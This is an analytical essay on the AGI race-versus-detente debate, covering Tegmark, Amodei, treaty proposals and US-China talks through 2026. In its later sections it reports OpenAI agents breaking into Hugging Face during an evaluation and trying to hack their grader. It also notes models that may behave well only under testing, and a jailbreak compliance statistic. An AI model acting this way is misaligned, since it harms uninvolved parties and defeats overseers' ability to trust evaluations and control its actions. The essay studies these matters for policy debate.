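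The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because banning an unsafe drug protects a country's patients whatever other countries do, but banning AGI doesn't protect a country from AGI built abroad. Supporters of racing therefore see a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates it with scores, in which each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Tegmark instead thinks each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. This goes further than Katzke and Futerman, who think a country should hold back if it can trust its rival to do the same.

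Several readers thought Tegmark had misjudged how leaders see their interests. They argued that some leaders would risk losing control of AGI rather than be defeated by the other side, and the earlier payoff example shows that this can be rational. Tegmark answered that the leaders had not yet understood the payoffs. He blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign, like those for tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, which he said had persuaded them that somebody would work out how to control AGI in time. If he is right, national self-interest will produce the detente only after his side has won the argument about the risk. One reader observed that this returns everyone to the debate they were having before his proposal.

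There was some evidence that both governments want to keep control of dangerous technology. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* notes that they had agreed not to put nuclear weapons under AI control. The post also found that Chinese leaders were mostly interested in specific applications of AI, which would suit a tool AI strategy. Tegmark wrote that Chinese leaders seemed more worried about extinction than Western leaders, though Noosphere89 considered his evidence weak.

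### Secret projects and cheap computing

One reader pointed out that a government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. The reader thought the plan could still work if each side trusted the other to apply its standards everywhere, but that would require the international cooperation Tegmark hoped to postpone. Tegmark had argued that armed forces want controllable AI. They do intend to build controllable AI, but that is less reassuring when a project's leaders wrongly believe they have solved the control problem.

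Another reader expected the two countries to agree to a pause only if each could verify that the other had stopped, and thought this would be much harder than verifying nuclear disarmament. The reader suggested a decentralised system in which countries choose which risks to monitor and exchange reports only with countries monitoring the same ones. Self-reporting makes the system easy to join, but it does not catch a country that lies. Someone else questioned the premise, arguing that leaders who really believed AGI would kill them would stop developing it regardless of what China did. That is Tegmark's own reasoning, and it depends on near certainty about the danger.

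Enforcement could become harder every year. Even if governments halted all large training runs and all construction of large data centres at once, one commenter argued, researchers would still find better algorithms and chips would still improve. The commenter predicted that within about ten years, an AI capable of improving itself would be within reach of small private data centres, then home servers, then ordinary personal computers. To stop everyone, governments would have to confiscate powerful computers, block encrypted traffic and inspect one another's secret military sites, which the commenter did not believe they would ever do.

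Ten years is only a guess, but it is half the couple of decades Tegmark is prepared to wait. Inspecting large data centres, as Katzke and Futerman propose, would therefore help only temporarily. A pause might still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to solve the control problem, and the first AGI would probably need a large data centre anyway.

### What to do if China refuses

The commenter Akash favoured cooperation and asked Tegmark what he would do if it failed. If strong evidence emerged that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans, Akash saw only two choices: try to reach AGI first, which is essentially the entente, or hope that China changes course as it gets closer. Akash thought the evidence in 2024 fell far short of showing this, and expected many people to exaggerate it.

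Tegmark replied that both countries would abstain out of self-interest, which did not answer the question. His argument implies that the United States should not build AGI even if China does, because a second uncontrolled AGI would not protect the country from the first. But he offers no way to stop the Chinese project.

But Akash's list left out some options. Export controls can slow a Chinese project without requiring an American one, and the tool AI strategy doesn't rule them out. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that carefully designed deterrence could discourage a rival from racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a regime in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Counter-considerations on AI Arms Races* expresses doubt that AI will make such sabotage easy. Stuxnet,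 the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, took several years to prepare, and China has far more technical staff than Iran, who are also better trained. Sabotage could also start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. Still, these options make China's refusal a weaker argument for the entente than it first appears.

### Reception beyond the comments

The essay was popular on LessWrong, where Tegmark published it. In May 2025, the forum's *AI Racing* topic page listed it with 224 points and 60 comments, ahead of Garrison Lovely's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, which had 144 points. LessWrong's podcast included a narration of *The AGI Entente Delusion*, as it automatically does for every post with at least 125 points. The essay drew less attention on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a link to it received one comment, which suggested that the post mention Tegmark as the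 author.

Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner is among the readers Tegmark answers by name on LessWrong. Mowshowitz took up the criticism four days after the essay appeared, under the heading "Assuming the Can Opener". The phrase comes from a joke about a stranded economist who plans to open a tin by assuming a can opener. Mowshowitz argued that Amodei assumes a solution to the control problem and then discusses who should benefit. Mowshowitz agreed with Tegmark that racing at full speed in the hope of finding the solution on the way is suicide.

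*AI #86* also gathered other people's reactions to Amodei's essay. Haydn Belfield pointed out that rivals could reject the entente's bargain and respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades. Andrew Critch defended the essay as a vision that helps AI developers work together. Critch was 97% sure that the control problem is tractable, a figure Mowshowitz called absurd, but put the chance that nobody solves it at 25%. Those odds fall far short of the guarantee Tegmark wants before anyone releases AGI.

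### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, published a related proposal in TIME and named Tegmark among those "thinking in similar directions". Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the United States, China and other signatories would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once public AI safety institutes decided that AI had come too close to loss of control. Existing AI and future narrow systems could continue. More general systems could also continue if their developers showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year.

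The treaty would give governments a shared commitment from the start, whereas Tegmark relies on each government to act alone. It would also let development continue until the institutes called a halt. A commenter on *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the LessWrong version of the article, asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The commenter also asked how the signatories would verify one another's compliance. The article says only that they would have an interest in doing so.

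The article modeled its threshold on those for nuclear reactors, but its figure is twenty times the meltdown risk that Tegmark cites as an example. The difference matters if the limit applies to each system separately. If a hundred systems each ran exactly the permitted risk independently for fifty years, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 10% under the treaty's figure and 0.5% under the meltdown figure. Regulators would need a limit for all systems together, because a single loss of control might be final for everyone, whereas a meltdown devastates one region.

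In the article, Tegmark placed some hope in Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election, and in his daughter Ivanka, who seemed to take the risk seriously. One LessWrong reader found this bizarre, believing that both had taken their views largely from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and so favoured the race that Tegmark opposes. The reply was that people who grasp how powerful AGI could be often come to worry about it, though that awareness might also increase the risk in other ways.

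*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) developed the treaty further the following March and reviewed other proposals made since 2023. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, described a broader trigger for a pause than the TIME article had. The institutes could call for one if they judged any of AI's risks unacceptable, including loss of control.

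## How the dispute developed, 2025 to December 2026

### Two camps, October 2025

A year after *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) divided people who work on AI safety into two camps. Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and wants its own company or country to build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it.

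Tegmark posted this on LessWrong on 22 October, to accompany a public statement from the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had signed a 2023 warning that AI could cause extinction. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, but none did.

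Tegmark's alternative was still controllable tools under binding safety standards, but he now added that countries could use them to seek economic and military dominance if they wished. This addition makes the plan more appealing to hawks, but it is hard to reconcile with the detente he had described in 2024.

A commenter who works at OpenAI refused to sign because nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to separate work on it from other AI research. The commenter also expected a ban to drive development into secrecy. Tegmark says in his post that the wording can wait until there is political will for a ban, as it did with laws against child pornography. This answers the objection about definitions but not the one about secrecy. Another reader, annoyed at having to choose a side, wanted to push for a global agreement while preparing for a world without one, and thought a relatively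 responsible developer should not stop alone.

Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments over binding standards like those for medicines and aircraft, but within eight months this was no longer true of Amodei.

### A lead to spend on caution, January to May 2026

The 2024 entente strategy had no step for controlling the coalition's own AI. Amodei added one in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In that essay he calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every democracy held back, he says, autocracies would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them.

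Amodei does think a "slight moderation" is possible. Democracies would deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, delaying them by a few years, and would use that time to build more carefully while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He believes China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years.

This resembles Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety, which Tegmark had left unanswered. But Amodei's buffer comes from slowing China, so American labs don't need to speed up to get it. Tegmark's plan doesn't rule out export controls. The remaining dispute is whether the democracies should use the extra time to build AGI carefully or wait until somebody can show that it is controllable.

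Amodei also explains why he expects care to be enough. He rejects the argument that an AI trained on many goals will inevitably learn to seek power because power helps with all of them. He writes that people who make this argument assume a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. He still considers destructive behaviour a real risk, and describes training as more like growing something than building it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disaster is certain, but Tegmark only said it was probable, and his demand for a demonstration of control does not depend on AI seeking power.

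The politics of Amodei's essay would make a bargain with Beijing harder. He wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. Chinese officials who suspected in 2024 that the entente was a slow plan to remove them would see the essay as confirmation.

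In May, Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026) that it wants the United States and its allies to lead China in AI. It thinks they could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if they stop chip smuggling, close Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, and prevent distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

Anthropic warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. This is very close to Tegmark's premise that racers cut corners, but Anthropic concludes that America should pull further ahead. A longer lead over China would not reduce the same pressure among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In his January essay, Amodei leaves that problem to a common legal framework within the democracies.

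The company also dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line. This doesn't answer Tegmark, whose finish line is the arrival of an AGI that nobody controls. It also creates a problem for Anthropic, because the leader in an endless contest never has an obvious moment to slow down. In the company's preferred scenario for 2028, the American lead is still growing, which suggests that nobody has used much of it to proceed more cautiously.

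### Two plans for licensing AI, June 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws because the risks were too vague to legislate against, but that they were now clear. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's release only because of these dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

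Tegmark had been comparing AI with aircraft and medicines since 2024, and Amodei now used both comparisons himself. Their plans still differ in several ways:

| | Tegmark | Amodei, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI, in tiers according to risk | Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power |
| Evidence | The company proves with numbers that it can control the system | Outside testers assess the four dangers |
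| Stage | Release, and development of potentially uncontrollable AGI | Mainly release |
| AGI | Waits until somebody can control it | Can go ahead if the risk is acceptable |

The two plans differ most in practice when the evidence is inconclusive. Under Tegmark's plan, a regulator who cannot tell whether a system is controllable must refuse it. Amodei's proposal lets the government act if it determines that the risks are unacceptable, which it may be unable to do when the evidence is unclear. Since nobody can reliably calculate the risk of losing control, hard cases may depend on who bears the burden of proof. Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems may soon need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials than those for aircraft, but he did not want to legislate for that yet.

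Amodei's geopolitics had changed less. He again proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would coordinate their safety rules, keep authority over their own affairs and reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would join. Tegmark also wants countries to harmonise their standards, but he would start with the United States and China together. Amodei would exclude China until it gave up methods its government uses to keep control.

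### The July break-in and the call to slow down

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack the platform. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cites an August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, and describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He writes that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance.

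A rule that covers only release would not have prevented the incident, because the harm occurred during testing. The incident makes Tegmark's comparison of AGI with pandemic research much more persuasive.

It also helped change Amodei's mind about how fast AI should advance. In the essay, published on 12 September, he wrote that companies must make AI more capable at a slower rate. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The other was that a more capable swarm, no better aligned than the one in July, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

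His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could inspect training as well as finished models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

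Amodei says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that matter. He says slowing down to study those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research. If he is right, supporters of racing can no longer say that researchers need stronger systems to have anything useful to study.

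A July report had reached similar conclusions. It recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed with Amodei, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger.

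Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But if the American lead is eight months and China keeps up its pace, a one-year delay puts China four months ahead. A two-year delay would use up even the longest lead that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028, and the swarm he fears could arrive in 2027. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but a delay that long would preserve the lead only if China slowed down too. His plan therefore depends heavily on coordination with authoritarian governments, which he promises to attempt only "to the extent this is possible".

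Hawks noticed the same problem. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but attacked the case for an overwhelming lead. He asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter, and how China would react if America gained the advantage Amodei wants. He also asked why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make everything else irrelevant. Tegmark raises this last question too, and it is the hardest one to answer for someone who has just warned that AI may escape control.

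In November, Amodei (2026) replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to people who treat the odds of disaster as fixed. He argues that the odds depend on how carefully people build the technology and that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though he gives no figure. He still calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This leaves Anthropic to judge whether safe AI is possible, whereas Tegmark would give that judgement to a regulator.

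But the November essay also proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would restrict development as well as release, which narrows the difference between the two licensing plans.

### How closely China is following

Amodei and Tegmark both assume a determined Chinese competitor, and much of the evidence about that competitor comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In May, Anthropic estimated that the United States led by "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. It expected a much wider gap in computing power, citing an analysis in which Huawei's AI chip output, measured by total processing performance, is 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

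The company also reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese labs take fewer precautions against misuse, but they provide little evidence about whether either country can control AGI.

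An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also describes Chinese labs as doggedly pursuing American ones, with a gap that narrows and widens. If an American lab reached superintelligence, according to the article, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, so the United States might not keep a monopoly for long. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2025 had found the American lead almost gone. Tegmark told the outlet that both countries were "barreling forward" for fear of losing their edge.

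Elgan (2026) argues in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* that American advances soon spread to China through distillation, hiring, academic collaboration and theft. Anthropic agrees that copying and smuggled chips keep Chinese labs close. If so, American progress speeds up China's, and an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Pacing would then have a smaller downside than the calculation above suggests, which supports Tegmark's view that the West's choices affect China's. The argument would be weaker if Chinese labs learned to improve their models without American help.

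The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence.

On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article is better evidence than Tegmark had in 2024 for his claim that Chinese leaders worry about extinction. But it does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it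 as the journal's own opinion.

### The evidence on control

The July break-in showed that a leading company could temporarily lose control of its agents and harm a company that had no part in the evaluation. It did not prove that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. In January Amodei saw "a good chance" that research on understanding and steering AI would produce useful results in time to matter. In November he wrote that control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Laws can enforce the last of these, but developers cannot see what is happening inside a model without research.

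Good test results might not settle the matter. Amodei notes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that dangerous behaviour may arise in training and still not appear in tests, because models can behave differently in different circumstances. A model that behaves well only during tests would score as well as one that behaves well everywhere. Even a reliable score would not satisfy Tegmark, because he wants a number for the risk of losing control, and a failure rate in tests cannot simply be converted into one.

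### Whether companies and governments will hold back

Tegmark expected each government to restrain its own companies out of self-interest, but by November the American government was mainly encouraging companies to restrain themselves. Amodei said that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. They can expose a careless company, but the accord is voluntary and gives nobody the power to refuse a licence.

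Amodei wants a law that goes further. Besides embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement, his November outline calls for risk assessments, testing, auditing and pacing the development of frontier AI as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. The outline would still let companies make AI more capable at a controlled pace, whereas the 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

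Until such a law exists, restraint depends on the companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits a tension in its strategy, because a leading company has more power to move its competitors towards safer practices, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. In September, Altman and Musk endorsed his call to slow down, but their endorsements are not binding.

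American leaders still spoke of AI as a race they had to win. Elgan quotes Trump saying in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if China pulls ahead, "nothing else matters". Tegmark thinks such leaders have not understood the danger, but another article from the Lowy Institute argues that both governments already know the technology is unsafe and are more afraid of the other getting it first. If that is right, better information about the danger will not be enough, and each government will also need some assurance about its rival.

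The two governments began to talk about this in the autumn. In late September Trump received President Xi at the White House for a summit. Hyams (2026) wrote beforehand, in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, that they were to discuss AI policy alongside the heads of the biggest AI companies. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move but insisted on keeping export controls. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions.

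Tegmark had expected cooperation to come after binding national standards, but these talks began while the United States was still relying on voluntary ones. A hotline could help each side learn of accidents, but it would not let either verify how fast the other was developing AI. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail, so it is unclear whether the guardrails would limit AGI development.
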